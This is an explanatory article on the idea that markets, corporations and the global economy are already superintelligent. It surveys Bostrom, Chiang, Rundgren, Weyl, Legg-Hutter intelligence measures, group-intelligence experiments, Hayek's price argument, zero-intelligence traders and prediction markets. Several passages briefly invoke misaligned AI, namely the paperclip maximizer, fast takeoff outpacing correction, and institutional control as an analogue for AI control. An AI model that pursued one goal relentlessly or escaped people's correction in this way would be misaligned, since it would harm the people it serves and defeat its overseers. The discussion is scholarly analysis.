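# The Global Economy as an Intelligent System and as a Model of Superintelligent AI

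## The claim and its three versions

Some economists, computer scientists and writers on AI hold that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of corporations, markets, states and other institutions, which are made up of people and do things no single person could do. Most of these writers draw a lesson from this about artificial superintelligence, the hypothetical AI system that would far outperform people at almost everything, but the lessons differ. Some conclude that such an AI is less frightening than it seems, since people have lived with markets for centuries. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger. Others leave the question of danger open and use institutions as evidence about what powerful AI might be like and how people might keep it in check.

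### Terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all tasks people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish this usage, especially in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) set the bar at an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls short because it can only play chess. The definition doesn't specify what the system must be made of. Bostrom allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so one can ask whether a company or a market might qualify.

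*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that its members can split up and work on in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. Institutions fit most naturally under the collective form, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. Anyone who calls today's corporations superintelligent is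 therefore using a less demanding definition than his.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, a slow one years or more. People who expect a fast takeoff usually imagine an AI that improves its own design, with each version better than the last at designing the next. They worry that nobody would have time to notice mistakes and correct them.

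Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it affects or serves want. Control is people's ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whatever it pursues. A system can have one without the other. A strict regulator may control a polluting firm without making it care about clean rivers, and a benevolent king whom nobody can remove may be aligned with his subjects but outside their control. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole long-term future. Arguments about superintelligent AI focus mostly on this kind of risk.

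On the economic side, an institution is any lasting set of rules and roles, such as a firm or a market. A firm is an organisation that decides as one body. It has a board, a budget and managers who give orders, and a court can fine it. A market is a setting in which separate parties trade. In the world wheat market, for example, buyers want a low price and sellers want a high one, but nobody runs the market or sets the price. The global economy is all firms and markets, plus the households that work and consume and the states that tax, regulate and buy. Unlike a firm, it has no competitors and no government above it.

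A writer can easily mix up the three versions by attributing the global economy's steady growth, the firm's single-mindedness and the market's opacity to one imaginary system.

### The reassuring version

The barest statement of the reassuring version is *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated the risks of AI. With its last steps spelled out, the argument runs:

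1. Markets are superintelligent.
2. Markets improve themselves exponentially.
3. Markets are hard to align.
4. Markets are black boxes: people cannot see how they work inside.
5. The case for AI as an existential risk is that AI has, or may come to have, these same four properties.
6. Humans have survived centuries with markets, so markets are not an existential risk.
7. Therefore the four properties are not enough to make something an existential risk.

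The first premise depends on two definitions. The writer defines a market as people and companies that trade goods, services and assets with one another, each for their own benefit. "Superintelligent" means only "more intelligent than unorganised humans", where intelligence is measured by the ability to produce goods and services. People would produce far less without markets, so markets are superintelligent by this definition.

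The writer's only evidence for self-improvement is that global GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) grows exponentially. To show that alignment is difficult, the writer points to failures that even supporters of free markets acknowledge: monopolies, trades in which one side knows much more than the other, and externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a trade and so are missing from its price. The writer supports the black-box premise with "I, Pencil", a well-known essay about how many strangers it takes to make a pencil. People buy and benefit from pencils without knowing who supplied the wood, graphite or rubber, let alone who supplied the suppliers.

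This is an argument by counterexample. If the four properties were enough for catastrophe, markets should have caused one, but humanity has survived. The conclusion that these properties are not enough is much narrower than the post's title. AI could still have a fifth property that markets lack, and someone who finds one can agree with everything in the post about markets and still fear superintelligence.

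This version depends most on the premise that markets are superintelligent in a strong sense, because a counterexample must have the property at issue. People who fear AI fear a system that outthinks them in nearly every field, and outproducing a crowd of unorganised humans may or may not require that kind of intelligence. It is also unclear whether markets are "self-improving" in the relevant sense, since a growing economy and an AI that redesigns itself might have little in common beyond similar growth curves.

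### The accusing version

Other writers accept much of this description and deny that it is comforting. Their argument, in a composite form, runs roughly like this:

1. Corporations, or the market as a whole, pursue aims of their own, chiefly profit and growth.
2. They pursue these aims with more ability and more resources than any individual has.
3. Their aims leave out much of what people value.
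4. People have lost much of their power to redirect them.
5. All this is true now, while superintelligent AI remains hypothetical.
6. Therefore corporations, or the market, are the misaligned intelligence to worry about.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a case of this kind in a BuzzFeed essay, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a critical reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarises his argument that hypothetical superintelligent AIs sound a lot like modern capitalism, because both optimise relentlessly for one goal and ignore the rest of human value. Capitalism's goal is money, and the AI's is paperclips, after a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them.

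According to the reply, corporations do resemble future superintelligences, but both belong to a larger class of "non-human optimizers". This class also includes evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for electability. In the reply, however, corporations are not a substitute for very smart computers, as its title makes plain.

Gunnar Rundgren, who writes books on food, farming and the environment, directs the charge at the market itself. In Resilience's *The Singularity is Already Here* (2018), he describes the market economy as the self-learning algorithm that has already taken over from human minds. The Singularity is the imagined moment when machine intelligence escapes human control. Rundgren argues that nobody decided the economy must grow. He says growth comes mainly from competition, and he thinks Japan's experience since the 1990s suggests that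 governments cannot command it for long. In his view, societies hand one decision after another to the market because it is efficient, at least while they can hide or export the externalities. This can look democratic because there is no ruler, but Rundgren objects that it also leaves nobody to hold accountable.

This version depends most on the premise that corporations or markets have aims of their own. Without it, there is nothing to be misaligned, and responsibility for the harm a company does lies with its owners, its managers and the laws they work under. The premise also means something different for a firm, which has a board and a stated purpose, than for Rundgren's market, which has neither and in which, by his own account, nobody decides. Chiang's title, which says that the real danger is not AI, also requires a comparison between corporations and superintelligent machines, because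 the machines could be worse even if corporations are powerful and badly aligned.

### The modelling version

The modelling version asks for less at the outset:

1. Institutions carry out cognitive tasks that none of their members could carry out alone.
2. People have been building institutions and trying to control them for a very long time, and history records how that went.
3. Institutions resemble advanced AI in the respects that matter for some question about AI.
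4. Therefore the historical record is evidence on that question, whether the answer is comforting or alarming.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lays out a research agenda along these lines. One of its examples is a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. The agenda consists largely of open questions. Do any human organisations have the characteristics that some researchers expect to set off an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement)? If so, should people expect catastrophe from organisations? If not, how do organisations differ from the AIs expected to undergo such an explosion? How similar is controlling an institution to aligning a powerful AI? Do the known methods of control work only by making a group less capable, or do some still work as the group grows more intelligent?

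The most doubtful premise is the resemblance, and AI Impacts gives several reasons for caution. People have no split between hardware and software, so measures that contain people may not stop a program from spreading. Nobody can split a human mind into cognitive modules and recombine them, which limits what a designer can build out of people. AI systems may also use methods very different from the human brain's, in which case organisations would be a poor sample of the possible superintelligences. The resemblance only has to hold for the question at hand, so it could hold for some questions but not others. For example, we might learn something useful about supervising AI from the history of auditing, but nothing about how fast AI will improve.

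The comparison can also run the other way, from institutions to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* presents today's AI as the newest member of a family that includes markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of them handle complexity through "coarse-grainings", simplified summaries such as a price, a census category or the statistical patterns inside a language model. On this view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and the useful work now is to study how AI collides with the older systems. The paper maintains that neither the older systems nor current AI have anything one could reasonably call intentions, which directly contradicts the premise on which the accusing version depends most.

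### How the idea developed

The comparison is nearly as old as the current meaning of "superintelligence". Bostrom raised and rejected it in his definition of the term. He argued that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. As an example, he noted that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

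Phil Goetz's early LessWrong post *The UFAI among us* took the opposite side, presenting corporations as AIs made of people ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI", an older term for misaligned AI). In April 2012, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, called the risk of a robot takeover very small and pointed to corporations as artificial agents that already share the planet with people. Bostrom's 2014 book treats collective superintelligence as a separate category and sets a demanding standard for what qualifies. Rundgren's article and the Slate Star Codex reply to Chiang both date from 2018.

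Later contributions deal less with corporations as rival creatures and more with markets and bureaucracies as machinery for processing information. Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) groups all three together. *Shoggoths amongst us* (July 2023), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, likens pre-modern local markets to slime mould cells that congealed into one vast market system. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories and a popular nickname for large language models.) *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (September 2025), on the economic historian Brad DeLong's blog, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems.

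### Glen Weyl's position

Two months later, on 19 November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research gave a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and he repeated it at Columbia University on 1 December. The talk's abstract, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), names religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. His reason, which would make superintelligence thousands of years old, is that they all show capabilities that humans do not have on their own (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*).

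Weyl argues that engineers make digital systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them in balance. He thinks this separation also makes the systems less useful, because they have no place in how people produce things. His model is James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats living things and their environment as one self-regulating whole. In discussing what counts as intelligence in a technological system, he gave more weight to whether the system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic than to whether it completes tasks in a human-like way.

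He illustrated the idea with Kaizen, the approach to continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and their part in it, which made them better at improving each step. No company can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to guess which information matters most.

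Much of the talk concerned common knowledge, which requires that everybody knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that they know. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they learn that everyone sees the same thing only when a child laughs in public. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social* reports how Weyl thinks societies lose common knowledge. China's "50 Cent Army" floods social platforms with distraction and division, which keeps people from forming a shared understanding. In Western countries, people badly overestimate or underestimate how far their political opponents tolerate violence, and the errors grow with each further layer of beliefs about what others believe. He warns that AI systems that learn from such an environment would inherit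 its instability.

His remedies are mostly designs for social media. He praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that sorts opinions into clusters and shows where the clusters agree. He also praised Community Notes, which attaches a note to a post only when people with different perspectives rate the note as helpful. He would go further and label every post with the communities that endorse or reject it. Communities could then pay to promote material that strengthens their cohesion. According to the abstract, the larger aim is for people, together with their machines and their environment, to become "a collectively self-aware global superintelligence".

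Weyl accepts the first premise of the reassuring version, or something close to it, but not its conclusion. He also does not share the accusers' hostility to corporations, which he counts among humanity's achievements, along with democracies and religions. He is closest to the modelling version because he wants engineers to learn from institutions, but he proposes a programme, whereas AI Impacts raises questions. His programme depends on an additional premise, that people can keep AI inside human institutions, under their feedback, as it grows more capable.

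## What it means to call a collective intelligent

Writers who disagree about whether markets and companies are superintelligent often apply different tests, and a collective can pass one and fail another. Weyl's test is whether a collective can do what no person can do alone. The test in the LessWrong post behind the reassuring version is how much the collective produces, and Bostrom's is how it compares with one human brain across many fields.

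### The Legg-Hutter score

Like Bostrom's test, the best-known formal definition of intelligence is based on breadth. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this phrase into a formula.

An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it deals with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well things are going. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after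 some rounds and change the guess.

The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is one environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length has very high complexity.
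- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that is ten bits more complex counts about a thousandth as much.

The formula gives narrow agents low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores below a crude program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation, because the crude program gains some reward in most environments and Deep Blue only plays chess. The score also doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so the formula could apply to a company.

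Researchers can only approximate the score, using a sample of environments, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey, describes a version for groups of agents: the mean reward a group collects across a set of test environments.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections to the score. The first is that it depends on the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. The second is that it heavily favours simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. This second problem matters a great deal for institutions because their main advantage over individuals is in complicated work. A company that can build airliners may score only slightly higher than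 a bright person who already does well in the simple environments.

The score is therefore more useful for explaining what "general" means than for ranking firms and people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score in this informal way. It sets its threshold for superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts.

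### The group test

Weyl's reason for counting institutions suggests a simpler test, on which a collective is intelligent if its joint result beats what its best member could achieve alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is the task, fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone, I is how the members interact, and g is what the group produces. The interaction term matters because members who never look at each other's work are just n separate workers.

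A group can pass this test for uninteresting reasons. Ten people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. Even with cognitive tasks, the result depends on the measure. AI Impacts notes that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. The ten pass if the measure is the number of patients seen, but fail if it is how well a given patient fares, because each patient still gets one therapist. Quantity has some value, as in Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but most people who call something intelligent probably have quality in mind.

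Many studies of groups use a lower standard, the average member. Suppose three friends enter a quiz, and one knows 70% of the answers while the other two know 40% each. If the team gets 60% right, it has beaten its average member, who knows 50%, but it would have scored higher by letting its best member answer every question.

### Output

GDP is a convenient measure for the LessWrong post's test, but it rises for many reasons unrelated to intelligence. If two identical islands merge their national accounts, the combined GDP is twice that of either island, although nobody has learned anything or made a better decision. GDP per person adjusts for population but not for capital or land. A country with a large gas field can have a very high GDP per person even with mediocre management.

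Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case of the same problem, a very complex environment in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. A high reward there is no evidence of intelligence. A gas field comes close to this, since it can bring in a high income almost regardless of what its owner does.

The post's definition partly avoids this problem because it compares people who have markets with people who don't. If both groups had the same land and tools, the difference in their output would be some evidence of how well markets organise work. But the post's evidence of self-improvement is the growth of world GDP over time, which combines the effects of better organisation, more people and more machines. GDP also leaves out externalities, so it counts all of a factory's output even if the factory poisons a river.

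### Six cases

The table applies the three tests to six systems. The verdicts are rough, and for the Legg-Hutter score they are informed guesses.

| System | Legg-Hutter score | Group test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten therapists | About that of one therapist | Pass on patients seen, fail on quality of care | Ten times one therapist's |
| Quiz team | Perhaps a little above its best member's | Varies from team to team | Negligible |
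| Ant colony | Low | Pass | Rises with the number of ants |
| Natural selection | Low | Does not apply | Every living thing, but with no market price |
| Large firm | Above one person's, perhaps only slightly | Pass on large projects, often fail on small ones | High, largely because of its size |
| World economy | Undefined until someone chooses its observations, actions and reward | Pass | The highest of any human collective |

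Ant colonies pass the group test because of how the ants interact, not just how many there are. When Argentine ants have two routes to food, most of them end up on the shorter one, though no ant compares the two lengths. Ants on the short route return sooner, so scent builds up there faster and attracts more ants. But if the short route opens only after the ants have marked the long one, they tend to stay on the long one. The colony solves problems as a group, but only in a narrow set of situations, so it does well on the group test and badly on the Legg-Hutter score.

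Natural selection produced eyes, wings and human brains, so it looks very intelligent if judged only by results. The group test doesn't apply to it, because organisms don't work together on a shared task that they could also attempt alone. On the Legg-Hutter view, speed of learning is a large part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. Natural selection works much like this. It would also do badly at the coin game, or at any other task that requires an answer within days.

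A large firm can design an aircraft that none of its engineers could design alone, so it passes the group test on that task. It may still write a worse speech than its best writer. AI Impacts leaves open whether there are measures on which large organisations haven't reached human level, and notes that "written by a committee" is an insult. A firm can at least take the Legg-Hutter test in principle, since one could give it a problem, show it the results and pay it according to how well it did.

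The test is much harder to apply to the world economy. Prices pass between parts of the economy, so they resemble signals between neurons more than observations of the outside world. Inputs from outside include weather, disease and ore deposits. The economy's actions would have to include everything people do for pay, even when they work against each other, as rival advertisers do. The reward is the least clear. GDP is a statistic that officials compile afterward, and the economy as a whole does not receive it as a reward. One could score the economy on human welfare or survival instead, and how intelligent it looked might then depend on which was chosen.

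How well a collective performs a task also depends on how the task is presented to it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) treats a universal test, one meant for any agent including communities, as a task combined with an infinite number of possible interfaces. Someone who wants the economy to solve a mathematical problem could offer a prize and take the best answer. The economy would then do about as well as the most capable person or team that hears of the prize. If they instead asked a firm chosen at random, the economy would do far worse.

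The paper also describes an earlier prototype that gave humans and simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces. Humans didn't clearly outperform the programs, which, according to the paper, suggests that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Nobody knows in advance how the world economy should score on an intelligence test, so a bad test would be harder to spot.

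### Evidence from human groups

Experiments on small groups are the most direct evidence that collectives can think better than individuals. AI Impacts gathered a sample of them, which it calls incomplete:

- Gordon (1924) asked people to estimate an object's weight. Group averages beat individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones.
- Shaw (1932) gave reasoning and word problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the problems that anyone could solve, groups succeeded much more often.
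- Gurnee (1936) found that groups completed mazes faster and with fewer false moves.
- Thorndike (1938) found that groups did better at vocabulary, limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords.
- Taylor and Faust (1952) used problems in the style of "twenty questions". Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.
- McHaney and colleagues (2015) studied the detection of lies. Groups that had worked together before beat newly formed ones, and earlier work had found no difference between newly formed groups and individuals.

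Most of these results favour groups, but they usually come from comparing groups with individuals in general, who are easier to outperform than a group's best member. Chance alone can produce a large gap. If four group members work independently and each has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The group then succeeds as long as it recognises the right answer.

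Shaw's study has better evidence that people improve each other's thinking. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor general intelligence. In the best-known modern study of collective intelligence, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They studied 699 people in two experiments. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiation and other tasks, and then played checkers against a computer. The second used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks,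 and ended with an architectural design problem.

A single factor, called *c*, explained 43% of the variation in group scores in the first experiment and 44% in the second. The next factor explained 18% and 20%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually explains a similar share to *c*, 30–50%. Across the two experiments, *c* correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly (0.26) with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

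AI Impacts includes this study in its survey, but the study provides little evidence about whether groups outperform individuals. The *c* factor measures how consistently some groups do better than others, and it could appear even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone.

The factor itself is also disputed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that it explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that low-effort groups and the nested structure of the data had inflated even that small share. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part.

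When Rowe and colleagues pooled the results, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate group tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at 0.06. This seems to favour Woolley, but the IQ figure rests on five samples, and around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses had found a correlation of about 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance.

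Later work hasn't settled the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that two factors fitted their data better than one, but they studied only 29 groups. They also describe a meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues, which covers 1,356 groups and puts the share of *c* at 44%. This is by far the largest body of evidence for *c*, but all the studies in it are by Woolley or her associates.

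*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs on problems with a single right answer. The members' individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence, far above Woolley's figure. On all five tests, pairs were also more accurate than their members had been alone. Accuracy rose from 55% to 86% on medical decisions, but only from 71% to 75% on geography. However, the comparison was again with the average of the two members, so a pair could gain simply by adopting the better member's answers.

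Small groups usually seem to beat their average member on problems with a checkable answer. The evidence that they beat their best member is thinner, and the evidence for a general intelligence of groups is weak outside one research network. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which the single factor appeared only on well-structured tasks, but much of what firms and governments do is ill-structured, with no agreed solution to check against. The experiments also involved only a handful of people for at most a few hours, so they are poor evidence about a company with 100,000 employees.

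### Consciousness and the global brain

None of the three tests determines whether a collective has experiences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel addressed this question in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). Materialism here is the view that consciousness comes from how matter is organised. Most materialists accept that a rabbit is conscious, and Schwitzgebel argues that they should say the same of sufficiently sophisticated aliens, even very strange ones. He imagines a species whose heads contain millions of tiny insects where humans have neurons. If such creatures can be conscious, then something can be conscious even if its parts are spread out or are themselves alive.

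The United States, with its citizens as parts, also processes huge amounts of information, monitors itself and responds flexibly to threats and opportunities. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist has no good reason to treat it differently. One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting materialism or by adding a rule that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts, but he finds such rules poorly motivated.

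This argument, sound or not, has little bearing on the comparison with superintelligent AI. A mouse is probably conscious, but it would lose to a chess program at chess. A company with no inner life could still outperform its employees, and the lack of one would not make it less dangerous.

The "global brain" thesis is easier to confuse with the claim about the economy, because it also describes a worldwide system with people as parts. In the version of the philosopher Susan Schneider, however, the system is built around AI. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues in four steps:

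1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means either superintelligent or, like today's chatbots, far beyond people in some respects and deficient in others.
2. At least one such AI becomes a global brain, an integrated and adaptive system of worldwide reach that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in it, both sending information to the system and receiving feedback from it, through anything from a phone to a brain implant.
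4. People who are connected in this way are part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the first and third steps already true. She finds the second hard to judge because such a system could have hidden capacities, but she expects it to be true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

Schneider's first step excludes most of economic history. By 1900, telegraphs and steamships had joined much of the world in one economy, but that economy contained no AI, so it could not have been a global brain in her sense, however intelligent it was. Her second step requires much more than a large number of connections. Li and colleagues found that a platform with over two million AI agents showed no collective intelligence, mainly because the agents rarely responded to each other.

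## How markets turn scattered knowledge into prices

Most people in a large economy never meet, but they constantly respond to each other because the prices they face change with what everyone else buys and sells. Anyone who thinks markets are intelligent in more than a loose sense has to explain which problems this process can and can't solve.

### Tin and pencils

In the classic explanation, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could have all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, who is good at a certain job, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Officials can't gather this knowledge in statistics without losing most of it, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that matter for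 decisions.

His example is tin. Suppose a large tin mine floods:

1. The factories that bought from the mine look for tin elsewhere and bid against its other buyers, so the price rises.
2. Other users of tin see the higher price. Most of them have never heard of the flood. A cannery that can easily switch to glass jars does so, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays more and carries on.
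3. The cannery's orders push up the price of glass jars. Some people who used jars switch to something else, whose price rises in turn.
4. The owners of other tin mines find that it now pays to dig poorer ore.

In the end, people have given up the uses of tin that were worth least to them, although nobody ever listed those uses. The cannery would have done the same if nothing had happened to the mine and someone had instead invented a new use for tin. Hayek considered this very significant, since it means that users need to know only how scarce tin has become, which they can learn from the price alone. The market works as a whole because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people would use less tin without an order from anyone, and so "move in the right direction", though he didn't think the result was perfect.

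Compressing so much into one number loses details that buyers may need. The cannery's manager can't tell from the price alone whether the mine will reopen next month or never, which matters a great deal if switching to jars means rebuilding the factory. The price also depends on what people can pay, so tin goes to the highest bidders, who may not be the people who need it most.

Leonard Read (1958), the founder of a free-market think tank, similarly argued in *I, Pencil* that no single person has all the skills needed to make an ordinary pencil, not even the president of the pencil company. The pencil contains cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi and, in the eraser, pumice from Italy. The workers who supply these materials don't have to want pencils; a graphite miner works for pay and may never have seen one.

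Read's conclusion that governments should leave "all creative energies uninhibited" doesn't follow from his story. His list of contributors includes lighthouse keepers, whom governments often employ. Much of the work also takes place inside firms, where people follow instructions instead of negotiating a price for each step. The pencil is evidence of what markets, firms and states can do together, and it is hard to tell from the story how much prices contributed.

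### Traders who bid at random

Neither essay establishes how clever the traders have to be. Economics textbooks usually assume that each trader makes the best possible choice. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) found that traders in one kind of market hardly need to be clever.

The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids while sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Many stock exchanges work roughly this way. In the laboratory version, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. If a buyer who values a unit at $100 buys it from a seller whose cost is $60, the trade creates a surplus of $40, whatever price they agree on. Allocative efficiency is the traders' total surplus as a percentage of the largest total surplus they could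 have achieved.

Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality* how the experiment came about. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, he taught a course on such trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly MBA students, first traded by keyboard. Supply and demand crossed at $82–86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties, although no student knew anyone else's values or costs. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common, and their prices were more volatile but also settled at $82–86.

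The students wanted their teachers to compete too, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a program with a one-line strategy. A seller asks a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and its value. The program has no memory, doesn't learn and isn't designed to make a profit, only to avoid losses. When twelve copies traded with one another, they reached an efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students', and Sunder and Gode spent months checking for a bug.

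They also tested random traders that would accept losses. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the efficiency figures (in percent) for five markets with different supply and demand:

| Market | Random, may trade at a loss | Random, never at a loss | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
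| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

A buyer who values the good at $180 picks bids between zero and $180, and one who values it at $90 picks bids between zero and $90, so the first usually outbids the second. Likewise, sellers with low costs usually undercut sellers with high costs. The traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade early, and the rest can then trade only at prices near the point where supply and demand cross.

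Sunder also used a simplified model of random traders to calculate how much each auction rule contributes to efficiency. Handing out a good without prices can reduce efficiency to almost zero if many people in line barely want it. Requiring people to honour their bids and giving priority to the highest bid together raise the worst case to 75%. Letting sellers as well as buyers make offers raises it to 81%.

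These results have limits. High efficiency is easy to reach, since even traders who accepted losses reached 90% in two of the markets. Efficiency also doesn't measure who gets the surplus. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that the random traders' profits were further from the theoretical prediction than human traders' profits. According to *Time Matters* (2021), the result holds only if supply and demand respond about equally strongly to price. Otherwise, such as when every seller has the same cost, traders need some ability to adapt in order to match human performance.

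A clever trading strategy can also make a market less efficient. In 1990, thirty programs competed for prize money in a double-auction tournament. The winner waited while the others haggled, then took the deal once a bid and an ask were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later simulations in which the more successful strategies spread. Efficiency was low once most traders used the winner's strategy, presumably because too few were left to haggle.

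*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that "market structure, not trader sophistication, does most of the work", and adds that the rules will matter even more when the traders are AI agents. This seems right for the experiment's task, but the experimenters told every trader what the good was worth to it or what it would cost to supply. In Hayek's economy, people have to put much of their effort into finding this out. The cannery's manager has to know what it would cost to use jars, and somebody had to invent the tin can. The rules of a double auction are very good at sorting knowledge that traders already have, but the experiment gives no reason to think that they produce new knowledge.

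### A betting market that learns

The random traders never improved from one day to the next. But a market can learn even if none of its traders ever change their minds, because money moves from those who are wrong to those who are right. The clearest demonstration comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 60 cents, one can read the price as a 60% probability that the event will happen.

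Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assumed that every trader follows the Kelly rule, a betting formula from the 1950s that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who believes that the event has probability p, and who sees a price of m, spends a fixed fraction of their wealth:

- If p is above m, they spend (p − m) / (1 − m) of it on shares in the event, at m each.
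- If p is below m, they spend (m − p) / m of it on shares that pay $1 if the event does not happen, at 1 − m each.

Dividing the money by the price of a share gives the number of shares. For trader i, with wealth wᵢ and belief pᵢ, this comes to wᵢ(pᵢ − m) / m(1 − m), where a negative number means shares against the event. Every share for the event needs one against it, so the numbers must add up to zero. This happens when Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − m) = 0. If we write each trader's wealth as a share of the total, then:

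m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth.

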